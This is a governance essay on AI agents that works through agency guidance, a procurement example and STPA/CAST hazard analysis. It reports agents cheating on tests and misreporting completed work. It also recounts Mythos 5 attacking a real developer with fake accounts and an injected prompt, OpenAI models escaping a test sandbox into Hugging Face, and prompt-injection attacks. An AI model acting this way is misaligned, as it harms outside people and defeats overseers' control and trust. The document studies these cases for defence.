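# Governing AI Agents on the Assumption That They Will Fail: Verification Across the Lifecycle and Design for Resilience

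## AI agents in use, and the stages at which they are governed

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through tools, with limited human direction. Organisations use agents to answer customers, write and test software, run payrolls and handle purchasing. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) describes one case in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Dayos, a Singapore-based automation company, replaced its own IT ticketing system with an agent that now receives every internal request. The agent handles about 60% of these requests, such as password resets, without an engineer.

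A failure is any action or omission by an agent that its operator did not intend or would not accept, whatever the cause. A mistaken payment is a failure, and so is one that an attacker arranged. In May 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) and five partner agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. They advised organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put resilience, reversibility and containment before efficiency. Resilience is the ability to limit harm, keep essential service going and recover. Reversibility is how fully, how quickly and at what cost someone can undo an action's effects. Containment means setting limits in advance on how far a failure's effects can spread.

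### The parts of an agent

IMDA acknowledges that there is no consensus on what defines an agent, but official descriptions list much the same parts. The central part is the model, usually a large language model (LLM), a program that generates text from patterns it has learned in very large amounts of writing. Instructions in ordinary language tell the model its role and limits. Tools connect it to other software so that it can search a database, send an email or order a payment. Permissions determine which tools and data it can use, and whether it can only read data or also write it.

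Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) divides memory into the state of a task, which disappears when the task ends, short-term memory, which lasts for a session, and long-term memory, which is stored in a database and carries over between sessions. The last part is the software that connects the others, which DTA calls the orchestration layer. It assigns tasks, gives agents access to tools and handles errors. Engineers also call the software around a model a harness, the term used in *ASD releases new guidance on the agentic AI harnesses*, a later notice from ASD's ACSC.

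A language model produces only text. To act, it outputs a short structured request that names a tool and supplies the inputs, and ordinary software carries out the request. For example, when an invoice arrives, the software passes its text to the model along with the instructions. The model requests a look-up of the matching purchase order, and the software runs it and returns the result. The model then requests a payment or, if there is a discrepancy, a message to the supplier. This cycle, which DTA describes as perceive, reason and act, repeats until the model signals that the task is complete.

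*Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of eleven regulatory instruments and industry frameworks, argues that the main weakness of legal definitions is that they don't account for this loop. Lawmakers tend to treat autonomy as a matter of degree, but agents differ in structure from systems that give a single answer, because they act with tools over repeated rounds. A rule that covers only the model therefore omits much of what determines an agent's behavior.

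IMDA distinguishes between an agent's action-space and its autonomy. Action-space is the range of things the agent can do, which depends on its tools and permissions. Autonomy is its freedom to decide how to reach a goal, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved. A coding agent that can read every file but change none has a small action-space, even if it plans its search entirely by itself. It becomes much riskier if it can also write and release code. An operator can therefore change the risk a great deal without changing the model.

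### When the output is an action

Failures of AI agents can do more harm than failures of other AI systems because people have fewer chances to intervene. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) make this point in a companion report to the Singapore Consensus, an international statement of AI safety research priorities. For example, a person who gets a draft email from a chatbot normally reads it before sending it, which serves as a check even though nobody designed it as one. If an agent sends the email itself, that check is lost unless someone builds a replacement.

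A mistake in one step can also cause mistakes in later ones. IMDA gives the example of a supply-chain agent that invents an inventory figure, which leads later steps to order far too much or too little stock. Some mistakes are harder to undo than others. A meeting scheduled for the wrong date is easy to move, but nobody can reliably recall an email sent to an outside party, and a signed contract creates obligations that remain after the error is found.

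An old weakness of language models also becomes more serious when they act on text. A model receives both its instructions and its working material as text, and it cannot reliably tell them apart. In an attack called prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as an email, a web page or an invoice, and the agent may follow them. ASD's ACSC and its partners describe a phishing email that causes an email-monitoring agent to download malware. A successful injection can make an agent take actions with whatever permissions it holds, rather than just give a bad answer as a chatbot would.

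A control is a measure that prevents, limits, detects or corrects a failure. For an agent that pays suppliers, a block on unknown bank accounts prevents some wrong payments, a daily cap limits the total, a comparison of payments with invoices detects errors, and a procedure for recalling money corrects them. Controls differ in how much they depend on the model's cooperation. IMDA recommends removing an agent's access to a tool rather than telling the agent not to use it. If the agent still has access, a prompt injection can add text that contradicts the prohibition, and the model may follow the attacker's text instead.

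Least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its present task needs, is the control that recurs most often in the guidance. The joint guidance gives a simple example of a breach, a calendar assistant that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. In Bengio and colleagues' version, access shrinks and grows with the task, and an agent needs explicit authorisation to obtain more. Least privilege reduces what an attacker gains by fooling the model, but it does not stop the attacker from fooling it.

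### Six stages and three roles

Who can put these controls in place depends on the stage the agent has reached. A developer builds the agent, a vendor sells it, and an operator runs it in an organisation. One company may do all three. The agent also depends on others, including the firm that trained the model and the providers of outside tools.

| Stage | What happens | Who holds most power |
|---|---|---|
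| Design | Setting the agent's purpose, tools, limits and points of human control | Developer |
| Development | Building and testing the agent, choosing components | Developer, with the vendor |
| Deployment | Connecting the agent to real systems and granting access | Operator, with the vendor |
| Operation | Supervising daily work and responding to failures | Operator, with the vendor |
| Change | Replacing a model, tool, instruction or permission | Whoever controls the part in question |
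| Retirement | Stopping the agent and removing its access and data | Operator, with the vendor where it hosts the agent |

The first four stages come from advice by ASD's ACSC and its partners. They address the advice mainly to developers for design, to developers and vendors for development, and to vendors and operators for the other two stages. They recommend that teams be able to return to an earlier version, but do not treat change or retirement as separate stages.

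Changes to an agent and its retirement each deserve a governance stage. A vendor can replace the model inside a product while the operator's permissions remain those written for the old model. IMDA asks organisations to define in advance which changes trigger a review, because changing one agent can disrupt others that depend on it. An agent that nobody uses may still hold working credentials. When an agent is retired, DTA wants agencies to shut down its processes, dispose of its memory, and remove or reassign its tools and logs.

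The division of power in the table puts operators at a disadvantage. A developer makes many lasting decisions before it knows where the agent will run, while the operator knows the setting but may know little about how the product works. The operator still has strong influence through what it buys and what access it grants. IMDA suggests asking vendors for narrowly scoped access keys and records of tool calls. If a vendor cannot supply them, the operator can look elsewhere or keep the agent away from sensitive data. Operators also remain responsible for systems they buy. DTA holds agencies that adopt its AI technical standard accountable for meeting it whether they build a system or contract for one.

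The boundaries between stages are less firm than they look in a table. DTA's *AI system lifecycle* has three phases, discover, operate and retire, and work can return to an earlier step at any point. Bengio and colleagues argue that agents blur the stages, because tests before release are a poor guide to how an agent will behave in varied settings with little supervision. They still use the stages to show where people can reduce risk, which is sensible as long as a stage's checks don't stop when the stage ends. Verification, which means checking by test or inspection that a control meets its specification, has a place in all six stages.

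### The main guidance

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, CISA (2026), announced the joint guidance on 1 May 2026. CISA and ASD's ACSC wrote it with the US National Security Agency and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security published a web version, *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), in July. The guidance is advisory. Its disclaimer says that the material is general and should not be treated as legal advice, and it excludes liability for losses.

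ASD's ACSC and its partners sort the risks into five groups:

- Privilege risks come from excessive access and from stolen or false identities.
- Design and configuration risks come from insecure set-up, such as a permission check that runs only when the system starts.
- Behaviour risks cover agents that pursue a goal in unintended ways, deceive people or fall to manipulation.
- Structural risks arise from the connections among agents, tools and outside components.
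- Accountability risks arise when nobody can reconstruct why an agent acted or who should answer for it.

The agencies then recommend practices for design, development, deployment and operation. These are hard to reconcile with a sentence near the beginning, where they tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. They also observe that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, and they recommend approval procedures for high-stakes actions. The most plausible reading is that they would prefer organisations to keep agents out of such work but expect many to use them there anyway.

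Singapore's framework for agentic AI is voluntary and addresses organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. The minister Josephine Teo announced it in Davos on 22 January 2026, according to *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a release from the country's digital ministry, MDDI. IMDA published version 1.5 on 20 May, with feedback from more than 60 companies, and updated it on 5 June. The framework's four dimensions are assessing and bounding risks at the outset, making people meaningfully accountable, implementing technical controls and processes, and enabling users to act responsibly. IMDA illustrates them with cases from companies such as Dayos. These cases show that firms can put the measures into practice, but they are weaker evidence that the measures reduce harm because they are not controlled comparisons.

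DTA (2026) announced the third document, the *Agentic AI addendum to the AI technical standard for Australian Government*, on 4 June 2026. It extends the existing technical standard for AI in Australian agencies with eight new statements, AGT.1 to AGT.8. Two apply to the whole lifecycle, and the rest cover design, data, training, evaluation, integration and monitoring. The addendum also extends an older statement on decommissioning.

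Criteria in the addendum that use the word "must" are conditions for meeting the standard, and DTA expects agencies that use agents to apply the addendum. But according to DTA's *Preparedness and operations*, the government's policy on AI only strongly recommends the standard, while it makes staff training on AI mandatory. A "must" in the addendum is therefore weaker than a legal requirement, except where it repeats a duty that agencies already have under legislation.

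In August, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre urged sandboxing (running an agent in an isolated environment), oversight and tight access controls, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. In October, three US agencies issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents with rogue agents, which Townsend (2026) covered in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*.

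### A procurement agent

The joint guidance describes a scenario that involves most of these matters. An organisation uses an agent to approve purchases and correspond with suppliers. For convenience, it gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and it checks the permissions only at launch. Over time, other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's outputs. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and gains the agent's access. The attacker can change contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert, and the logs look normal because every action runs under a trusted identity. Security specialists use the term "confused deputy" for this pattern, in which a party with little authority gets one with more to act on its behalf.

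The weak point here is the operator's management of access rather than the model. The operator granted the agent too much access at deployment and never revisited the grant during months of operation, even as what depended on the agent changed.

Some invented figures give the example a scale. The agent makes 10,000 payments a month, worth $15 million. The 200 payments above $10,000 make up 40% of the value. One payment in 1,000 is wrong, for instance because it goes to the wrong supplier or pays the same invoice twice. If errors strike large and small payments at the same rate, an average month looks like this:

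| Payments | Number | Total value | Average value | Wrong payments | Value of wrong payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above $10,000 | 200 | $6 million | $30,000 | 0.2 | $6,000 |
| $10,000 or less | 9,800 | $9 million | about $918 | 9.8 | $9,000 |
| All | 10,000 | $15 million | $1,500 | 10 | $15,000 |

A wrong payment above $10,000 therefore occurs about once every five months, and a small one about every three days. The last column includes the full amount of each wrong payment, so the real loss is lower wherever the organisation recovers some of the money. Assuming the same error rate for payments of all sizes is reasonable for accidental mistakes but not for attacks, because an attacker can choose which payments to divert. Diverting one large payment of average size would take as much money as two months of ordinary errors.

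## Why plan on the assumption that agents will fail

The procurement agent will make about ten wrong payments in an average month, and its operator cannot know in advance which ones. The operator can try to make the agent more accurate, or prepare for the errors that remain. The joint guidance from ASD's ACSC and its partners gives priority to preparation in the last sentence of its conclusion. They write only that agents "may" behave unexpectedly, however, and they offer the advice only until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature.

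The agencies do not set out their argument in one place, but its parts appear throughout the document:

1. Agents sometimes act in ways that nobody intended.
2. Testing before release cannot rule this out.
3. Some of these actions do serious harm before anyone can intervene.
4. Organisations should therefore plan their deployments around failure.

The agencies illustrate unintended action with an agent that disables security updates to avoid restarts, because its goal is to maximise a system's uptime. They observe that small changes in wording can alter test results and that tests only partly reproduce real conditions. They also warn that intervention may be difficult because agents can work faster than people can monitor them.

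The conclusion also depends on a premise the agencies don't state, that preparing for failure is worthwhile. Whether it is depends partly on how many tasks the agent performs. If the agent fails on each task with probability p, and the failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure in n tasks is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The procurement agent performs 10,000 tasks a month with p = 0.001, so its chance of failing at least once in a month is above 99.99%. If its developer reduced p by a factor of 100, the chance would be about 10% in a month and about 70% over a year.

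The size of the loss also limits what a safeguard is worth. Leaving attacks aside, a recall procedure that recovers half the value of the procurement agent's wrong payments is worth at most $7,500 a month. The agencies tell organisations to put resilience before efficiency but do not say how much efficiency to give up, so each operator must make this kind of calculation itself.

### What the assumption means

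Assuming that agents will fail means planning what to do if they fail, which is different from forecasting that they will. For example, a company that keeps a procedure for recalling payments has decided what to do if a payment is wrong, without predicting that today's payments are.

An operator can assume that an agent will fail without distrusting every output. If the agent makes ten errors in 10,000 payments, having people check every payment would remove most of the benefit of using it. The operator can instead let most payments through unchecked, as long as a cap limits the total and staff have a way to recover money afterwards.

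Security specialists have an older maxim, "assume breach", which means designing a network as though an intruder were already inside it. But an agent can fail even when nobody is attacking it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, makes this distinction in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). It separates attacks such as prompt injection, and models with deliberately planted backdoors, from cases in which an uncompromised model causes harm, for instance by pursuing the wrong objective.

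Some controls help in all of these cases. Least privilege limits what either an intruder or an erring agent can do. But a system that checks for stolen credentials will not detect an agent that pays the same invoice twice under its own valid identity.

### Misbehaviour in tests

Much of the evidence on unintended actions concerns cheating on tests, because tests have explicit rules and evaluators can check whether an agent broke them. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, though it had not prompted any model to cheat. AISI counted a run as cheating if the model went outside the task's scope or did something the rules explicitly prohibited. It used an automated monitor to check the full record of each run, and it treats its figures as lower bounds because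 the monitor may have missed some cases. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes how one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, raised concerns about prohibited actions, then carried them out anyway.

CAISI searched older evaluation records for cheating, such as solving a task with information that the test's designers did not intend the agent to have. People confirmed each case of successful cheating that it reported, but NIST warns that the figures reflect what its search tool detected and are not absolute measures of any model's behavior. Such cheating is relevant to operators, even though much of it does no damage outside the test, because it shows agents breaking a rule when doing so helps them finish a task. How often a model cheats depends on the scenario, so one that cheats in 1% of test runs will not necessarily mishandle 1% of invoices.

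These models cheated without an attacker's help. The security start-up Gray Swan (2025) and AISI also tested agents in a public red-teaming contest, where participants attack a system to find its weaknesses. From 8 March to 6 April 2025, participants competed for $171,800 in prizes by trying to induce 44 harmful behaviours in 22 models, whose names the organisers withheld. Of their 1.8 million attempts, 62,000 (3.4%) succeeded.

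Even if only 3.4% of attacks succeed, an agent that reads email from strangers has little protection, because an attacker can keep trying. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would have a roughly 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts, and a 97% chance in 100. Real attempts don't have equal, independent chances, because participants can learn from earlier ones and some models or behaviours are probably easier to target. The contest's models date from early 2025, so its results are better evidence of how repeated attacks add up than of how well current models resist them.

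### The AISI incident

In July 2026, one of AISI's tests led to unintended actions against real people. The test used capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately given the models internet access, and the safeguards that normally restrict cyber activity were off. Anthropic developed Mythos 5, the model responsible for most of the trouble.

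AISI's technical report, which Willison (2026) quotes, describes 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 122 attempts at two challenges. Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. In the worst run, it attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software the target relies on. It submitted malicious code to a real developer's project and created several fake accounts to pressure the developer into accepting the code. It also tried to plant a prompt injection aimed at other AI coding assistants. The attempts failed, and AISI (2026) says they caused no real-world harm.

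Two mistakes in the set-up made misbehaviour more likely. AISI had configured the tasks incorrectly, leaving them with no apparent solution, and it said that this pushed the models towards more transgressive methods, as Cyber Daily reported. AISI also had not told the models to avoid social engineering, which means deceiving people to gain access. It had not been clear to AISI that models with alignment training, which is meant to make them act as intended, needed such an instruction. The 21% rate is therefore no guide to ordinary use. But operators can easily make the same mistakes, by setting an agent an impossible task or leaving out a prohibition that seemed too obvious to write down.

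Mythos 5 had called the people it was attacking "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined whether better information would have stopped the model. In long tasks, an agent periodically replaces its working record with a summary. The researchers edited the summary from just before the attack, adding evidence that the developer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue with simulated tools, and separately asked it about the situation.

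With about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. With 16 edits, it still attacked in every run the researchers observed. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Five other models frequently attacked in situations where, if asked, they said an attack would harm real people. A model's correct answer about a rule is therefore weak evidence that it will follow the rule during a long task. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that an operator would normally put such a prohibition in the main instructions, where it might have more effect than in a summary.

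The researchers then ran eight models through 100 simulated security challenges to see whether the models would attack outsiders who had nothing to do with the task.

| Model | Runs with an attempt to deliver malicious code | Main reason in the model's reasoning for not going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
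| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it met or expected obstacles. An operator who gave it wider access might remove those obstacles. A model's written reasoning may not show what caused its behaviour, and the researchers caution that their results come only from cybersecurity challenges.

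Cases this serious seem to be rare. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million records of its models' activity, mainly from testing and training. The search confirmed four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems, and found no others of similar severity. It did not cover the AISI incident. Four in 481 million is not a failure rate, because a first scan flagged only 9.2 million records for signs of internet access, and in most of the others the model probably had no chance to reach an outside system.

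There is strong evidence that agents sometimes act in unintended ways. It is much less clear how often they do so in everyday business, because most of the tests involved hard security problems, deliberate attacks or missing safeguards.

### Testing and intervention

AISI specialises in testing models, yet it said that the activity in July was "to an extent and severity we did not anticipate". In April 2026, after good results in tests of whether models would sabotage AI safety research, it had already warned that it could not conclude that they would never do so in real conditions. It had tried a limited number of scenarios, and the models might have behaved differently because they recognised a test.

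The joint guidance goes further and argues that weaknesses in current evaluations can make it nearly impossible to validate an agent's security reliably. That is too pessimistic about some controls. For example, an operator can test whether its payment system rejects a transfer above a fixed limit without having to predict what the model will do.

The July incident supports part of the claim that people may intervene too late. The activity began on 25 July, but AISI's security team did not notice unusual data transfers until 28 July, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. The team contained the incident about an hour after discovering it. Because the agents' attacks failed, the case does not show that an agent did serious harm before the team noticed.

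The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) describes a test in which agents did get into an outside company's systems. OpenAI's models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype, exploited a previously unknown software flaw to leave their test environment. They then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI researchers, to get the solutions to the test. As in AISI's test, the usual safeguards were off. Detection can also take much longer than three days. One of Anthropic's four incidents dates from January 2026, but the company did not identify it until August.

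METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by an independent evaluation group, includes 25 incidents that involve both overreach and deception, and five in which the agent took steps that could have fooled its user even on closer review. The agent did not effectively disable monitoring or erase the evidence in any of them, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught them all. Organisations that do not watch their agents are therefore partly to blame for late intervention. Monitoring helps less when an action takes effect at once and is hard to reverse, such as sending confidential data to an outsider.

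### Objections to the argument

In April 2026 the legal blog Data Protection Report argued that most agents should have fixed behaviours defined and enforced by ordinary code. On this view, code rather than the model should control which tools an agent can use, and builders should specify in advance what counts as success and failure. The blog compares this to the flight controls that stop a pilot from banking an aircraft too steeply. It accepts that detecting failures afterwards has some value, but calls it "the wrong layer to lean on".

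Much of this fits with planning for failure. A limit in code that holds whatever the model outputs is a form of containment, and an operator should use one wherever possible. But code cannot settle every question. It can restrict payments to approved suppliers, but it may not be able to tell which of two approved suppliers an ambiguous invoice refers to. If code could settle all such questions, the organisation would not need an agent. The blog leaves some room for judgement within its limits. Fixed barriers can also fail, as OpenAI's test showed, so an operator needs a plan for that.

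Falling failure rates could soon make the assumption out of date, but the evidence from Anthropic's models is ambiguous. Attempted attacks fell from 60% of runs for Mythos 5 to 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5. However, the newer models also showed far more awareness that they might be in an alignment test, a possibility that Mythos 5 raised in only 2% of runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or test awareness explains the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently attribute it to better alignment.

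OpenAI's models moved in the other direction, with attempts rising from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. This trend is uncertain too, because GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, and it might act differently in a real setting.

Even a real fall in the failure rate might not reduce the number of failures. If agents become ten times more reliable and an organisation gives them ten times as many tasks, it will have as many failures as before. According to The Decoder, AISI also warns that the consequences of cheating could grow even if the rate of cheating stays the same, because more capable models may find ways to cheat that do more harm and are harder to detect. A sustained fall in failures would still be a good reason to relax some controls, and the agencies allow for this by offering their advice only until methods mature.

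Another complaint, that the assumption is empty, is largely right. Any outcome is consistent with the statement that an agent "may behave unexpectedly", and an operator cannot prepare for everything. The assumption becomes useful when the operator names particular failures, such as a duplicate payment, a payment to a fraudulent bank account or an unauthorised change to a contract, and decides what to do about each. The operator does not have to foresee every cause, though. A daily cap on payments limits the loss from a misread invoice, a prompt injection or a fault nobody has thought of.

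### Low-risk tasks only

The most contested part of the agencies' advice is to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Critics object that this gives up much of the value of agents. In the procurement example, the loss depends heavily on what counts as low risk. If every payment counts as sensitive, the agent can only prepare payments for people to release. Checking 10,000 payments a month at three minutes each would take 500 hours, about the working time of three full-time employees.

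Suppose the operator instead withholds only the 200 payments above $10,000 from the agent. People would spend ten hours a month on them, and the agent would still handle the other 98% of payments. The expected value of the agent's wrong payments would fall from $15,000 a month to $9,000. The operator would keep most of the labour saving, although an attacker could still divert many small payments.

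The agencies do not say whether they mean the risk of a task before or after controls. The difference matters because a cap on payments, or a delay before money leaves the account, can make the same task much less dangerous. The case for the stricter reading, risk before controls, is that operators may overestimate their controls while evaluation methods are weak. An operator that cannot tell how well its other controls work is safer keeping the agent away from a sensitive system altogether.

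The agencies' wording is inconsistent. They use "only" in the introduction to the joint guidance, but in the conclusion they tell organisations to deploy agents incrementally, "beginning with clearly defined low risk tasks". In July 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate also recommended starting with lower-risk uses before expanding an agent's autonomy and privileges. It described agents as a potentially powerful aid to cyber defenders, whose work often requires access to sensitive systems. Low-risk work makes more sense as a starting point than as a permanent limit, provided that operators expand an agent's role based on evidence rather than habit.

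Organisations already use agents for more than the strict version of the advice allows. According to the agencies, agents already used in critical infrastructure and defence support mission-critical capabilities. More ordinary uses can exceed the limit too. The agent at Dayos, the Singapore company, handles password resets, and an impostor who obtained a reset could take over an employee's account.

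The agencies give no figures for how common this use is. In January 2026 CAISI was still asking developers and security researchers whether organisations had widely deployed agents on the open internet, and how far they followed existing security guidelines. An organisation that already relies on an agent for sensitive work may be unable to withdraw it quickly, but it can still reduce the agent's access and prepare to recover from its failures.

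## Working out which failures to prepare for

An operator could list the procurement agent's parts and ask how each might break. The model might misread an invoice, or the connection to the bank might go down. This finds some of the failures worth preparing for, but misses those that occur even when every part works as specified.

Suppose a supplier emails an invoice and also uploads it to the organisation's purchasing portal. The intake software gives each copy its own reference number. A duplicate check compares the reference numbers and finds no match. The agent receives two invoices that have passed every check and approves both. The organisation pays twice, yet an engineer who tests each part against its specification will find nothing wrong.

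*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes similar accidents with older technology. The software on the Mars Polar Lander spacecraft had to shut down the descent engines when sensors on the legs detected touchdown. The sensors were expected to give a false signal when the legs unfolded, but the software requirements did not mention this. The software treated the signal as a landing and cut the engines 40 metres above the surface. In another case, a rental company fitted cars with an anti-theft device that disabled them if they moved with the engine off. On a moving ferry, the devices worked as intended and disabled the cars, which could not leave until tow trucks arrived.

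ASD's ACSC and its partners argue that agents' security risks often come from interactions like these, so analysing one component at a time is not enough. They recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method developed at MIT, and its security extension, STPA-Sec.

### Failures, hazards and losses

STPA starts from the harm to be prevented rather than the system's parts. A loss is harm to something stakeholders value, such as money, a reliable supply of goods or confidential information. A hazard is a system state that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. In Leveson and Thomas's example, a nuclear plant releases radioactive material. Whether anyone dies depends partly on the wind, which engineers cannot control, but they can work to prevent the release.

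If the procurement agent approves a payment to a fraudster's account, the approval is a failure. The organisation has now committed money it does not owe, which is a hazard. The loss occurs only if the money leaves and nobody can recover it. Training slides from SREcon (2025), a conference for engineers who keep large software services running, note that "Hazard states give you time". Staff who notice the approval before the bank acts on it can still cancel the payment.

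### Applying STPA to a payment

An analysis of the procurement agent could begin with two losses: the organisation loses money it did not owe, or an unpaid supplier stops delivering. The corresponding hazards are that the organisation has committed money it does not owe, and that a valid invoice is still unpaid after its due date. Leveson and Thomas advise leaving causes out of the hazards, because naming one cause too early makes others easier to overlook.

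The analyst then draws the control structure, which shows who can give commands to whom and what information comes back. A simple version for the procurement agent looks like this:

| Controller | What it controls | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance manager | The agent | Set limits, change access, suspend | Payment reports, supplier complaints |
| Agent | The payment system | Approve or hold a payment | Payment status, invoices, delivery records |
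| Payment system | The organisation's bank account | Send or cancel a transfer | Bank confirmations and statements |

Drawing the structure can expose missing feedback. In the joint guidance's procurement scenario, the organisation checks permissions only at launch. A manager could remove excess access at any time but receives no information that would prompt them to do so.

The finance manager's reports should also come from the payment system or the bank, not from the agent, because an agent's account of its own work can be wrong. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) presents eleven case studies of problems with agents that could use tools. In several cases, agents reported completing a task when the state of the system contradicted their reports, according to Constellation Research's *Agents of Chaos paper raises agentic AI questions* (2026).

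The next step is to examine each control action in four ways. The analyst asks whether a hazard could follow if the controller:

- does not give the command
- gives it when it is unsafe
- gives it too early, too late or out of order
- stops it too soon or applies it too long.

Each unsafe case must describe the real circumstances, not what the controller believed. Analysts include a case even if a safeguard already exists, because the safeguard may not work. They then turn each case around to get a constraint, which is a condition that must hold to prevent it. For "approve payment", the results could be:

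| Type | Unsafe case | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The agent leaves a valid invoice unapproved past its due date | Three working days before the due date, the payment system must send any unapproved invoice to a named employee |
| Given when unsafe | The agent approves payment to an account that is not the supplier's | The payment system must reject any account that an employee has not confirmed by calling a number already on file |
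| Given when unsafe | The agent approves an invoice that the organisation has already paid | The payment system must reject a second payment for the same supplier and the supplier's own invoice number |
| Too early | The agent approves payment before the goods arrive | The payment system must reject the approval until the warehouse records the delivery, unless the contract requires advance payment |
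| Out of order | The agent approves a large payment before an employee consents to it, by reusing consent for an earlier one | Each consent must name one invoice, payee and amount, and the payment system must accept it only once |
| Applied too long | A monthly payment continues after the contract ends | The payment system must reject recurring payments dated after the end of the contract |

The last type applies only to recurring payments, because a one-off approval has no duration. The case of reused consent comes from *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (2026), which addresses actions that happen out of order or more often than allowed.

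Leveson and Thomas place each constraint on the controller that gives the command, here the agent. But a language model may not follow an instruction, so the table assigns each constraint to the payment system instead. Staff can test each constraint before release by submitting a test invoice, which they could not do with an instruction to "pay carefully".

The constraint on unapproved invoices also guards against the side effects of the other constraints. If the checks wrongly stopped 1% of the agent's 10,000 monthly payments, staff would have 100 more invoices to review each month. At three minutes each, the reviews would take five hours, and suppliers would go unpaid if nobody did them.

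The last step is to write scenarios that explain how each unsafe case could come about. The agent could approve payment to the wrong account for several reasons:

- A forged email announces new bank details, and the agent updates the supplier's record.
- Another agent with access to the records changes the account.
- The agent replaces its working record with a summary that omits a warning about the account.
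- An employee "confirms" the account by calling a number in the forged email.

Scenarios often lead to further constraints. For example, the forged email is a reason to bar the agent from editing bank details at all. The table specifies a number already on file because of the employee's mistake. To cover security, the analyst also asks how an attacker could bring about each cause.

STPA also covers commands that go wrong after the controller gives them, and equipment that acts without a command. The attacker in the joint guidance's scenario could approve payments without the model making any mistake, so tests of the model alone could miss the problem. The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University (SEI, 2026) reports a similar weakness in red teaming of generative AI, which often targets the model instead of the system and lacks a connection to real-world harm.

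### Investigating incidents with CAST

For past incidents, the joint guidance recommends a companion method, Causal Analysis using System Theory (CAST). Investigators use the same kind of control structure, but ask why the controls did not prevent the loss. Google says its engineers use CAST to review incidents and STPA to analyse hazards.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* warns that looking for a single root cause gives investigators an illusion of control, and they may fix a symptom while the same accident keeps happening. In the procurement scenario, they could name the compromised tool as the root cause and remove it, but the agent would still have excessive access, and the next compromised tool could do the same damage. Investigators using CAST would also examine why the organisation granted such broad access, why nobody reviewed it, and why the approvals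 set off no alert.

CAST deliberately avoids assigning blame. People may speak more openly as a result, but an insurer or a court still needs to know who was responsible and for how much. *AUDITA* (2026) proposes a certified record of agents' actions that could be used both for blame-free analysis and for assigning responsibility.

### Failure mode analysis and threat lists

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) is an older method in which an analyst asks how each part of a system could break, what would follow and often how likely that is. It suits problems such as an outage of the bank connection. It works less well when parts influence one another, because it assumes that each part behaves the same in isolation as it does in the whole system. An analyst who used FMEA on the duplicate invoice could easily find no fault in either the intake software or the duplicate check.

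Leveson and Thomas say that in every comparison STPA found all the causes that older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. Leveson developed the theory behind STPA, so independent evidence is useful. *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) compared STPA with FMEA and fault tree analysis, which works backwards from an unwanted event. The 21 participants, all students at the University of Stuttgart, found software safety requirements more effectively with STPA, but STPA took them the longest. The experiment supports the claim about thoroughness and contradicts the one about cost, although experienced analysts might get different results.

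Threat lists are quicker to use. The joint guidance includes the Open Web Application Security Project (OWASP) list of top ten threats to agentic applications among its further resources. The agencies caution that MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI, and OWASP's separate list for language models focus on weaknesses in models and may miss attacks unique to agents.

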